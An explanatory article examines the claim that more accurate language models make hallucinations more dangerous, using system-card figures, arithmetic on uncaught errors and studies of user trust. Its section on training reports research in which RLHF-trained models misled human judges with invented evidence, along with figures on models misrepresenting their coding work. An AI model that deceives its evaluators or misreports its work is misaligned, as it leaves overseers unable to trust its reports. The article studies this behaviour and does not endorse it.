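# More Believable Hallucinations as Language Models Become More Accurate

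## What the GPT-4 system card said and where the idea came from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting which words are likely to come next. Likely words sometimes form false statements. AI researchers use the term "hallucination" for false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. Developers try to make hallucinations rarer, and people may naturally assume that fewer hallucinations make users safer.

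In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and the company's measures against them. The *GPT-4 System Card* warned that "hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful". The reasoning is that people who find a model reliable come to trust it, look less hard for its mistakes, and miss the ones that remain.

### Hallucination, overreliance and automation bias

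OpenAI separated two kinds of hallucination. A closed-domain hallucination departs from a text that the model is supposed to stick to, such as when a summary of an article includes information that is not in the article. An open-domain hallucination is a false claim about the world, made without reference to a supplied text. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a multiple-choice question asked for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer named Elvis whose father was an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley, but the right answer is Perkins, since Presley's father wasn't an actor.

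The two kinds differ in how easily a user can check them. Checking here means testing an answer against anything other than itself. A user can compare a bad summary with the article they already have, but they have to know the answer or look it up to catch the wrong Elvis.

A hallucination rate can count whole answers or individual claims, and the two rates can differ widely. If one of an answer's twenty claims is false, the whole answer counts as wrong, but only 5% of its claims do. Some writers also use "hallucination" more broadly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), a legal paper on AI regulation, includes flattery, oversimplification and a false appearance of consensus. The narrower sense is enough here.

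Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, or trusting the model more than its accuracy warrants. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) also includes delegating decisions that people should make themselves. People can also disregard a model that is right. In *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) treat both as failures because either can make a person and a model perform poorly together.

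Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Early work on it dealt largely with aircraft cockpits. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe it as a critical challenge now that AI has entered healthcare, law and public administration. Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, but a user who cannot tell that an answer is wrong may accept it without being biased.

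### The argument in the system card

The argument appears in two places. In section 2.2, on hallucinations, OpenAI explained that people come to trust the model when it gives truthful information in areas they know something about. People can judge the answers in those areas, and the danger arises when they extend the same trust to areas they don't know. For example, a pharmacist who has received fifty good answers about drug doses from a chatbot has strong evidence that it is reliable on that subject, but little evidence that it is reliable on tenancy law.

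In Section 2.13, on overreliance, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 still made up facts and stood by incorrect statements, often more convincingly than earlier GPT models. It attributed this to the model's authoritative tone and to the accurate, detailed information that may surround a false statement. A reader who checks three details and finds them correct has some reason to trust a fourth without checking it.

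OpenAI then listed causes of overreliance. Users may not watch for errors because they trust the model, may supervise it too loosely for the task, or may use it in fields where they lack the expertise to see a mistake. Dependence can also erode users' skills over time, which would leave them worse at spotting errors even if their trust in the model didn't change. The company concluded that overreliance "likely increases with model capability and reach", and that users become less likely to challenge or verify responses as mistakes become harder to detect and general trust grows. The existing defences were documentation and hedging language, though OpenAI suspected that hedging might foster overreliance too.

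### What OpenAI measured

The evidence that GPT-4 was more truthful is fairly solid. On OpenAI's internal tests, it scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. For the open-domain test, the company collected real-world data that people had flagged as not factual, reviewed it and, where possible, built a factual set to compare with the model's output. For the closed-domain test, it used human evaluators and GPT-4 itself as an automatic classifier.

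These figures are differences between scores, so they do not determine how many errors remain. A 19-point rise from 50% to 69% removes 38% of the errors, while one from 75% to 94% removes 76%. In the technical report, OpenAI gave the same 19-point gain for a set of nine "adversarially-designed" factuality evaluations, which count answers that agree with an ideal human response. That gain measures whole answers rather than single claims, on questions the company designed to be hard. It does not estimate how often GPT-4 misled people in ordinary use. On TruthfulQA, a public test built around plausible falsehoods, OpenAI put accuracy at around 60% after its work on hallucinations, against 30% for an earlier version, so about 40% of answers were still wrong.

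Sections 2.2 and 2.13 report no experiment on how users respond to a more accurate model. OpenAI did not measure whether users trusted GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5 or checked it less. The closest thing is a mention of "early studies" on hedging, without a design or a number. The card cites one work, its reference 96, for the claim that users verify less as trust grows.

That reference, *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), is a Microsoft literature review that draws on about 60 papers from several research areas to explain how overreliance arises, how to measure it and how to reduce it. Passi and Vorvoreanu worried that policymakers' calls for human oversight made users the last line of defence, while overreliance made them bad at the job. The review dates from June 2022, before GPT-4 finished training in August and ChatGPT appeared in November, so it can support a general expectation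 about people and AI systems but includes no observations of anyone using GPT-4. OpenAI was appropriately cautious, writing that hallucinations "can" become more dangerous and that overreliance "likely" increases. Researchers have since run experiments on trust in language models, yet *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* still called the subject understudied in 2025.

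### An older argument from DeepMind

A group led from the AI laboratory DeepMind had made the same point about language models more sharply in December 2021, fifteen months before OpenAI. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that a model that is right 99% of the time may "arguably" pose a greater hazard than one that is right 50% of the time, because people are more likely to rely heavily on the better model and its errors then have more serious consequences. Like OpenAI, they offered this as reasoning and ran no experiment.

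They did supply a premise the argument needs, that errors will persist in good models. A language model learns which sentences are likely, and likelihood is an unreliable guide to truth, even when the training data is clean. In an example from Weidinger and colleagues, a model trained on the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may well rate "Leila owns a cat" as likely too. They also noted that advanced models gave detailed, correct information in some circumstances and incorrect information in others, which is the pattern that would mislead the pharmacist.

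The idea has since appeared in legal scholarship. Li and colleagues describe an "accuracy paradox" in which regulators and companies treat accuracy as the cure for hallucination, even though greater accuracy can increase blind trust and lead people to check less. They do not oppose making models more accurate. Their argument is also conceptual, so it restates the hypothesis without testing it.

### Three links

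The warning depends on three claims, each of which could fail on its own:

- The errors that remain are harder to spot.
- Trust rises with accuracy.
- Checking falls as trust rises.

All three claims concern the catch rate, the share of a model's wrong answers that the user notices. Errors that are harder to spot would lower it even if readers' trust never changed. The claims about trust and checking must both hold, because trust does no damage if people keep checking as before.

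OpenAI claimed that errors can be harder to spot because of their tone and the accurate information around them. Weidinger and colleagues invented an example that shows the effect of accurate information. A user asks how traffic rules differ between India and the UK, and the model answers that cars drive on the left in India and on the right in the UK. The statement about India is true, which makes the false one about the UK more believable, and a driver who believed it could crash.

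OpenAI's training methods may be a further reason that hallucinations become more believable, though the company did not draw this conclusion. To reduce open-domain hallucinations, OpenAI trained on ChatGPT output that users had flagged as not factual, so errors that no user noticed could not enter the data. For closed-domain hallucinations, it had GPT-4 list the hallucinations in a response, rewrite the response without them and check again, for up to five rounds. Any hallucinations GPT-4 did not detect stayed in the response. Both methods should work best on conspicuous errors, which would leave inconspicuous ones as a larger share of those that remain.

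Greater accuracy may not be the reason users trust a new model more. Users who never check a model's answers have little chance to learn that it is better than the old one, and may trust it because it is fluent or because they know the company that made it. It is also reasonable for users to trust a model more as it improves, if their trust rises in proportion to its accuracy. They are overrelying on it when they trust it more than its accuracy justifies.

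A user who checks answers at random finds an error about once in five checks when 20% of answers are wrong, and about once in twenty-five when 4% are. Checking takes time, so a perfectly rational user would check the more accurate model less and miss a larger share of its errors.

### Danger per error and total harm

"More dangerous" can mean that each remaining error is likelier to do damage, or that all the errors together do more damage than before. The two readings come apart with a little arithmetic. Call a wrong answer that the user accepts an uncaught error. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *c* is the catch rate, then

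uncaught errors per answer = *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose an older model gets 20% of its answers wrong and users catch half of the errors. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong and users miss 100 of them. A newer model gets 4% wrong, but its users check less carefully and catch only one error in ten, so they miss 36 of the 40 errors. The chance of missing a given error has risen from 50% to 90%, so OpenAI's warning holds for each error. But the number of missed errors has fallen by almost two thirds. If each missed error does as much harm as before, total harm has fallen too.

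With these starting figures, fewer errors would get through even if nobody checked the newer model's answers, because it makes only 40 errors in all and 100 used to get through. The number of uncaught errors can rise only if the new error rate is higher than the old rate of uncaught errors, which is 10% here. Other starting figures can give different results, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Answers wrong | Errors caught | Uncaught per 1,000 answers | Chance that an error gets through |
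|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 50% | 100 | 50% |
| Newer model, large improvement | 4% | 10% | 36 | 90% |
| Newer model, modest improvement | 12% | 10% | 108 | 90% |
| Older model, careful users | 20% | 90% | 20 | 10% |

If accuracy improves only modestly and users lose the same amount of vigilance, uncaught errors rise from 100 to 108. If users of the older model had caught nine errors in ten, even the large improvement would raise uncaught errors from 20 to 36. Total harm is most likely to rise where the gain in accuracy is small or where people previously checked carefully.

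DeepMind's comparison looks different when errors are counted per answer. A model that is right 99% of the time makes 10 errors in 1,000 answers, and one that is right half the time makes 500. Even if users of the more accurate model catch none of its errors, users of the other would have to catch more than 98% of its errors to miss fewer. People who keep using such a model are unlikely to catch that many, though a lot of people would stop using it. The more accurate model is therefore almost certainly safer per answer.

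The stronger reading can still hold if people change how they use the model. Weidinger and colleagues based their argument on heavy reliance and on more serious consequences when the model is mistaken, and OpenAI wrote of "reach" as well as capability. People may give a trusted model weightier tasks, which makes each uncaught error more harmful, and they may ask it far more questions. In the example above, the newer model's uncaught errors do as much harm as the earlier 100 if each of the 36 is about 2.8 times as harmful, or if people ask the newer model about 2.8 times as many questions.

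## Whether the errors that remain are harder to spot

OpenAI's models have become considerably more accurate since the GPT-4 warning, though the size of the gain depends on what a test counts. The most useful figures for ordinary use are in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, with its predecessor, o3. OpenAI gave the models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them browse the web. Another language model, also with web access, then checked the answers for factual errors. In the accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the share of claims with any error fell from 12.7% to 4.5%, and the share of answers with at least one major error fell from 22.0% to 4.8%.

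Errors remained common on hard questions without web access. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% wrongly, compared with 46% for o3. Errors fell much more between two smaller models because the newer one often declined to answer. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and gave no specific answer to the other 52%.

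Error rates from different system cards can't be read as a single trend. AIgazine, an AI news site, reported the rates from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2. In that update, GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of answers. Its original card had put those rates at 4.5% and 4.8%. The first rate is about a quarter of the earlier figure and the second is about 50% higher, so OpenAI probably changed the test. Not every release was an improvement, either. GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking on both measures before GPT-5.2 Thinking did better.

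OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and changed the hallucination rates in its launch post within a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. The first listed a rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A later copy listed 2% and 9.4%, and OpenAI then restored the original numbers. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card had "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

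| Test | What it counts | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5 card | Claims with any error | o3: 12.7% | gpt-5-thinking: 4.5% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5 card | Answers with a major error | o3: 22.0% | gpt-5-thinking: 4.8% |
| SimpleQA, no web access | Wrong answers | o3: 46% | gpt-5-thinking: 40% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5.2 card | Incorrect claims | GPT-5 Thinking: 1.1% | GPT-5.2 Thinking: 0.8% |
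| Ordinary ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5.2 card | Answers with a major error | GPT-5 Thinking: 7.3% | GPT-5.2 Thinking: 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra launch post | "Hallucination rate" | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 4.2% |

### The o3 exception

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, gave more correct answers than the earlier o1 but also hallucinated more. On PersonQA, the company's internal set of questions about public figures, o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for o1. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI attributed both increases to o3's tendency to make more claims overall. The smaller o4-mini hallucinated on 48% of the questions, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*.

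The problem was worst when o3 had no web access. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 card, o3 got about 24% of its claims wrong when writing biographies, while the older GPT-4o got under 6% wrong. With web access, o3's rate on the same biographies was below 6%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. On ordinary ChatGPT prompts, also with browsing, o3 and GPT-4o each got around 13% of claims wrong. So a user could reasonably have thought o3 was the better-informed model and still have received more false statements from it on some subjects.

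### Errors that nobody reported

A falling hallucination rate doesn't show whether the remaining errors are harder to spot. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is particularly unsuited to showing this, because it used ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had noticed and reported factual errors. In the section "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users", OpenAI measured how often Astra's new answers contained any error and how often they repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the reported ones.

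This test includes only conversations in which somebody noticed something wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 plausible ones, and users report half of the obvious errors but only 2% of the plausible ones. OpenAI would receive reports of 50 obvious errors and 2 plausible ones. A new model that corrected every obvious error and no plausible ones would eliminate 96% of the reported errors, but only half of all errors.

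The test can catch some unnoticed errors, because the first measure counts any mistake in the new answer, including mistakes that the original user missed. But it excludes conversations in which the user missed every error. The selection also favours new models, because OpenAI chose cases that an earlier model had got wrong, and a different model of equal overall accuracy would probably get some of them right. OpenAI warned against reading the results as error rates in ordinary use, since it picked conversations especially prone to hallucination.

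Improvements in accuracy can differ a good deal between flagged cases and other prompts. Peters reported in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on conversations flagged for factual errors. The reduction was 52.5% on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance.

The test on ordinary prompts in the GPT-5 card is better suited to the question because it does not depend on complaints. It can count errors that no user noticed, as long as the grading model finds them. To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. When OpenAI's researchers examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. These people were checking claims one at a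 time, specifically to decide whether each was true. An ordinary reader, who is usually trying to get something else done, would presumably miss more errors.

### Crude errors and plausible ones

Training later models, like training GPT-4, probably removes more of the errors that people have noticed than of those nobody has. An invented example shows how this can lower the share of errors that people catch.

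Plausible errors can make up a growing share of a model's mistakes even as they become rarer. For example, if a model makes 80 crude errors and 20 plausible ones, readers who catch 60% of the crude errors and 10% of the plausible ones will catch 50 of the 100. If a new model makes 8 crude errors and 10 plausible ones, the same readers will catch about 6 of the 18. Their catch rate falls from 50% to 32% because more of the remaining errors are plausible, but the number of errors they miss also falls, from 50 to about 12.

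OpenAI's own figures give only mixed support for a shift toward errors that are harder to spot. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, answers with a major error fell by 78% and claims with any error by 65%, which suggests that the worst errors declined fastest. Between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, on the later test, major errors fell by less than incorrect claims did (21% against 27%). Major errors also aren't always obvious, since a wrong drug dose could be very serious and still look normal.

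Queen and Zou (2026), at Stanford University, provide better evidence in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

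In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely fabricated a citation. Hallucinations in niche subjects became less common but did not disappear. This roughly fits the selection effect, because anyone can expose a fake reference by searching for the title, while a false statement about a niche subject may take an expert to recognise. However, Queen and Zou measured how common each weakness was, not whether readers could spot it.

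Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can make errors harder to spot because an error that agrees with the reader is less likely to look like one. It does not seem to be rising across the board. Praise that follows a user's stated preference was one of the three effects that grew, but six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer hold, and newer models no longer tend to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also reports no significant upward trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024 (p = 0.136), although every model tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations.

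An exaggerated account of what a real paper established is harder to spot than a fake reference, because a search for the title will not reveal the problem. The reader has to open the paper and understand it. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) studied this using 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers. Models made open questions sound partly answered and overstated what related work had shown. When asked for a judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. All six leading systems had similar gaps, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points.

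Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but also had larger gaps between their judgement and what they told the user. This is close to the pattern OpenAI warned of, in which knowledge and misleading answers increase together. But the result comes from one narrow task, and an answer that fails to call a question open is not always false. The fault could also be corrected, as clear reporting rose from 8% to 95% when Zyskind built a fixed answer from Astra's own judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited.

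### Readers who check only what looks wrong

How much a plausible error matters depends on what prompts people to check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, a quarter described comparing it with other sources, and 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they already knew. The true share who check for those last reasons may be higher, since the researchers didn't ask about them directly.

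Checking only the answers that look suspicious is a sensible way to save time, and it works well against crude errors. But people have to judge how an answer looks before they know whether it is right. "Presley" would probably pass as the surname of a rock singer called Elvis, so most people would never look up the father's occupation and discover that the answer is Perkins. Kelley and colleagues likewise warned that users who wait for suspicious results may skip verification when the only errors are hard to detect.

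If a user checks only the answers that look suspicious, the share of errors they catch is the chance that a wrong answer looks suspicious multiplied by the chance that a check then exposes it. Suppose every check succeeds. If 40% of a model's errors look suspicious, the user catches 40% of them. If only 10% of a newer model's errors look suspicious, the same user catches 10%, despite being just as diligent. The user can't easily notice this change because they don't find out about the errors they never check, so the model will seem more accurate than it is.

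Whether an error looks suspicious depends partly on how the chatbot presents it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more readily users put aside their usual doubts about machines, even when the information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". This suggests that errors do not have to be subtle to go unnoticed. The effect would also apply to an inaccurate chatbot, so it is not a consequence of models becoming more truthful.

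### Errors that training makes more convincing

Besides leaving persuasive errors in place, training may make errors more persuasive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with the help of a second model that predicts their ratings. People can only reward what seems right to them. If they give a high rating to a wrong answer because it is well argued, the model is trained to argue well for wrong answers.

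Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to spot in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long reading passages were correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. Judges accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs. After training, the models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests. The time limit probably made the judges easier to fool, but chatbot users are often in a hurry too.

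*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is often cited for the same conclusion, but its evidence is different. It compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transforming information. Early models often avoided questions. Larger models with more training in following instructions did so less often, but much more often gave wrong answers that looked sensible. Human reviewers accepted roughly 10% to 40% of the wrong answers. The researchers found no level of difficulty at which, across the tasks, either the models made no mistakes or people reliably caught them.

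These people may have missed errors because the questions were hard for them. When a model starts answering questions it used to avoid, many of its new errors will fall outside the reader's knowledge, even if its style hasn't changed. A plainly worded false claim about tenancy law can fool the pharmacist, though a housing lawyer would catch it at once. Invented evidence for the claim might fool the lawyer as well. Wen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of persuasion by comparing models before and after RLHF on the same tasks.

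Later results suggest that developers can undo some of the damage training does. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI acknowledged that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because success earns a high reward. It therefore rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks. When researchers removed the images from questions about charts, o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. On programming tasks, the rates were 47% and 17%. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work on coding tasks four times as often as Astra.

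These tests use situations where the developer already knows what an honest answer would be. They are good evidence that training can reduce familiar kinds of deception, but they can't rule out misleading habits that no grader has learned to recognise. Even a perfectly honest model would still make some errors that its readers can't judge. If it sincerely misstated tenancy law, the pharmacist would have to look up the law to find the mistake.

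## How a more accurate model changes trust and checking

To decide whether to look up the tenancy law, the pharmacist has to weigh the time it would take against the damage that a wrong answer could do. A check is worth making when

error rate × chance that the check catches an error × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check.

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and the user loses 60 minutes to each error that gets through. Checking a wrong answer then saves 48 minutes on average, so checking saves time overall if more than 2/48 of answers, or about 4.2%, are wrong.

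If 10% of a model's answers are wrong, the user saves time by checking them. Checking misses one error in five, so 2% of answers are uncaught errors. On average, the user loses 3.2 minutes per answer: 2 to checking and 1.2 to damage from uncaught errors. If a newer model gets only 3% of answers wrong, checking takes more time than it saves. The user stops checking, so uncaught errors rise from 2% to 3% of answers, but the average time lost falls to 1.8 minutes per answer.

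A more accurate model can therefore let more errors through even when its user reasons perfectly. In this example, that happens only if the new error rate is between 2% and about 4.2%. Above that range, the user keeps checking. Below 2%, the model makes fewer errors in total than got through before. Near the upper limit, a small drop in the error rate can sharply increase the errors that get through. If 4.3% of answers are wrong, the user checks and fewer than 0.9% get through, but if 4.1% are wrong, the user doesn't check and all 4.1% get through.

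### When less checking does harm

Users who know the error rate and bear the whole loss themselves can't be worse off with a more accurate model, because they stop checking only when that saves them time. But somebody else often bears part of the loss. Suppose the user's employer loses 300 minutes to each uncaught error. If the user stops checking with the new model, the employer's average loss per answer, including time spent checking, rises from 8 minutes to 9. If the user keeps checking, it falls to 3.8. Checking would leave the user only about half a minute worse off per answer, so the employer could easily afford to pay for the checks.

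Users may also be wrong about the error rate. Suppose a user gets used to 3% errors in one field and then asks about another where 15% of answers are wrong. The user loses 9 minutes per answer without checking, but only 3.8 minutes with it. OpenAI described this danger when it wrote about people extending their trust to areas they don't know.

| Answers wrong | User checks? | Errors that get through | User's cost per answer | Employer's cost per answer |
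|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 2% | 3.2 min | 8 min |
| 3% | No | 3% | 1.8 min | 9 min |
| 3% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.4 min | 3.8 min |
| 15%, but user expects 3% | No | 15% | 9 min | 45 min |
| 15%, and user knows it | Yes | 3% | 3.8 min | 11 min |

Both problems also arise in the more general model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026). A worker decides whether to give a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. The gain from checking is the AI's error rate, times the chance of detecting an error, times the benefit of redoing the task, minus the effort of checking. This is the same rule as above, except that redoing the task takes effort and may fail. The worker's institution has more at stake in the result than the worker does, and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

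In this model, workers do the task themselves, delegate it and check, or delegate it without checking, and a small change in the AI's accuracy can switch them from one to another. In the main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. When Huang and colleagues raised the AI's success rate by five percentage points, some workers became more valuable to the institution and others less so. The latter included workers who were efficient at the task but poor at detecting errors, because they stopped doing the work themselves and delegated it without checking. More workers lost value this way if they believed the AI's success rate was 70% when it was 65%.

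These results depend on parameters that the researchers chose to illustrate the mechanism. The researchers also showed how to estimate the parameters from real data, using a clinician who diagnosed 17 of 38 cases fully correctly alone and 15 with AI help, in about a third less time. The model would predict that AI help saves time and somewhat reduces accuracy, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

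### Missed failures in flight simulators

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system looked for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed high or stayed low for some people, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it missed.

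This comparison is between steady and changing reliability, so it doesn't show that people miss more failures when a system is more reliable. It is relevant to OpenAI's warning only if a more accurate model also seems more consistent. The experiment does support the idea that people check less when checking takes attention away from other tasks. When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable it was.

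Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, used a flight task in two studies to examine the effect of reliability, alongside task complexity, trust and experience. Bailey (2004) had earlier concluded in a dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, that complex tasks and long experience may severely impair people's ability to monitor highly reliable systems for unexpected states. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gave attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias. Attention matters most when an operator could see the failure by looking, and a chatbot's user often can't.

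### Advisers with good and bad records

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's record affects how readily people believe its next claim. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

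The table gives the share who switched in the fifth conversation. "Feedback" means that participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students, unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students, unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
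| 3: students, right and very confident | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: students, right and very confident | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: adults recruited online, confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The results with feedback partly support the warning. In Experiment 1, when the adviser's final claim was false, it persuaded 23 of the 24 participants who had seen a perfect record (96%) and 15 of the 21 who had seen a mixed one (71%), though these groups are small. Across true and false final claims together, the adviser with the perfect record shifted participants' confidence significantly further towards its view (p = 0.026), but the difference in how many switched was not significant (p = 0.086). The difference was clearer in Experiment 4 (90% against 55%), again with true and false claims combined.

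Even if the gap between 96% and 71% is real, a model would need to make only about a quarter fewer errors for the total number of uncaught errors to fall.

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference. In Experiment 2, about nine in ten participants switched answers, both when the adviser had always been right and when it had always been wrong. In Experiment 3, the researchers assigned feedback at random, and the adviser always argued against a correct answer that the participant felt sure about. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded slightly more people than the one that had always been right, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.351).

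For questions whose answers people never learn, this is evidence against the warning. If people believe a bad adviser as readily as a good one, a more accurate adviser misleads them less often.

Participants noticed some of the errors. In Experiment 2, they estimated that the adviser with the perfect record had been wrong less often than the others, but they were no more likely to follow it. In Experiment 1, participants rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, and 61% still switched to its answer. People's stated trust is therefore a poor guide to whether they will accept an answer.

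Trust also started high. In Experiment 4, the language model won 83% of the disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any record, while human advisers won 50%. After four correct answers the model won 90%, but this increase was not significant. The model had argued for the truth more often in those first conversations, which may have hidden some of the effect. Among more similar cases, its share rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041), though a different comparison gave a weaker result (p = 0.098). A good record may therefore add some trust, but the clearest changes were losses of trust after feedback revealed errors.

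People may mostly keep their initial trust in an accurate model. Jones and colleagues concluded that their results did not support the concern that occasionally unreliable models are especially harmful, but they considered the high initial trust arguably more troubling.

The experiments have several limits. The first three used psychology students at one American university, and nobody earned extra money for being right. The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false statements, so it may have been more convincing than a chatbot that is wrong by accident. They also excluded people who said they had consulted outside sources, so the experiments measured whether people believed the adviser but could not show whether a good record makes people check less.

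### Paying to use a tool that makes errors

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that people respond only modestly to the number of errors they see. In this preregistered experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

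If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, each use would be worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the record they saw. The value fell by 20 cents between the best and worst records, but the average bid fell by only 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own ability or disliked the risk. Still, bids for the more accurate tool were higher by less than its accuracy seemed to justify, which is the opposite of overreliance.

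Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured how much people wanted to use the tool, and they might check its work just as carefully when they use it more.

### Accepting wrong answers

People may rely on an AI system before they have any evidence that it is accurate. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, because the language model in the experiments almost always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

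In the first experiment, people without AI advice declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could ask for it declined 6% of the time. In a repeat of the experiment, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, when nothing was at stake, people got 27.5% of answers right without AI and 9.2% right with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

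Marcoccia and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so they could not test whether more accurate models make people less careful. Their results show that people can trust a model even when its answers are inaccurate. But participants may have trusted the model because other chatbots they had used were usually right, which would fit OpenAI's account of how trust spreads.

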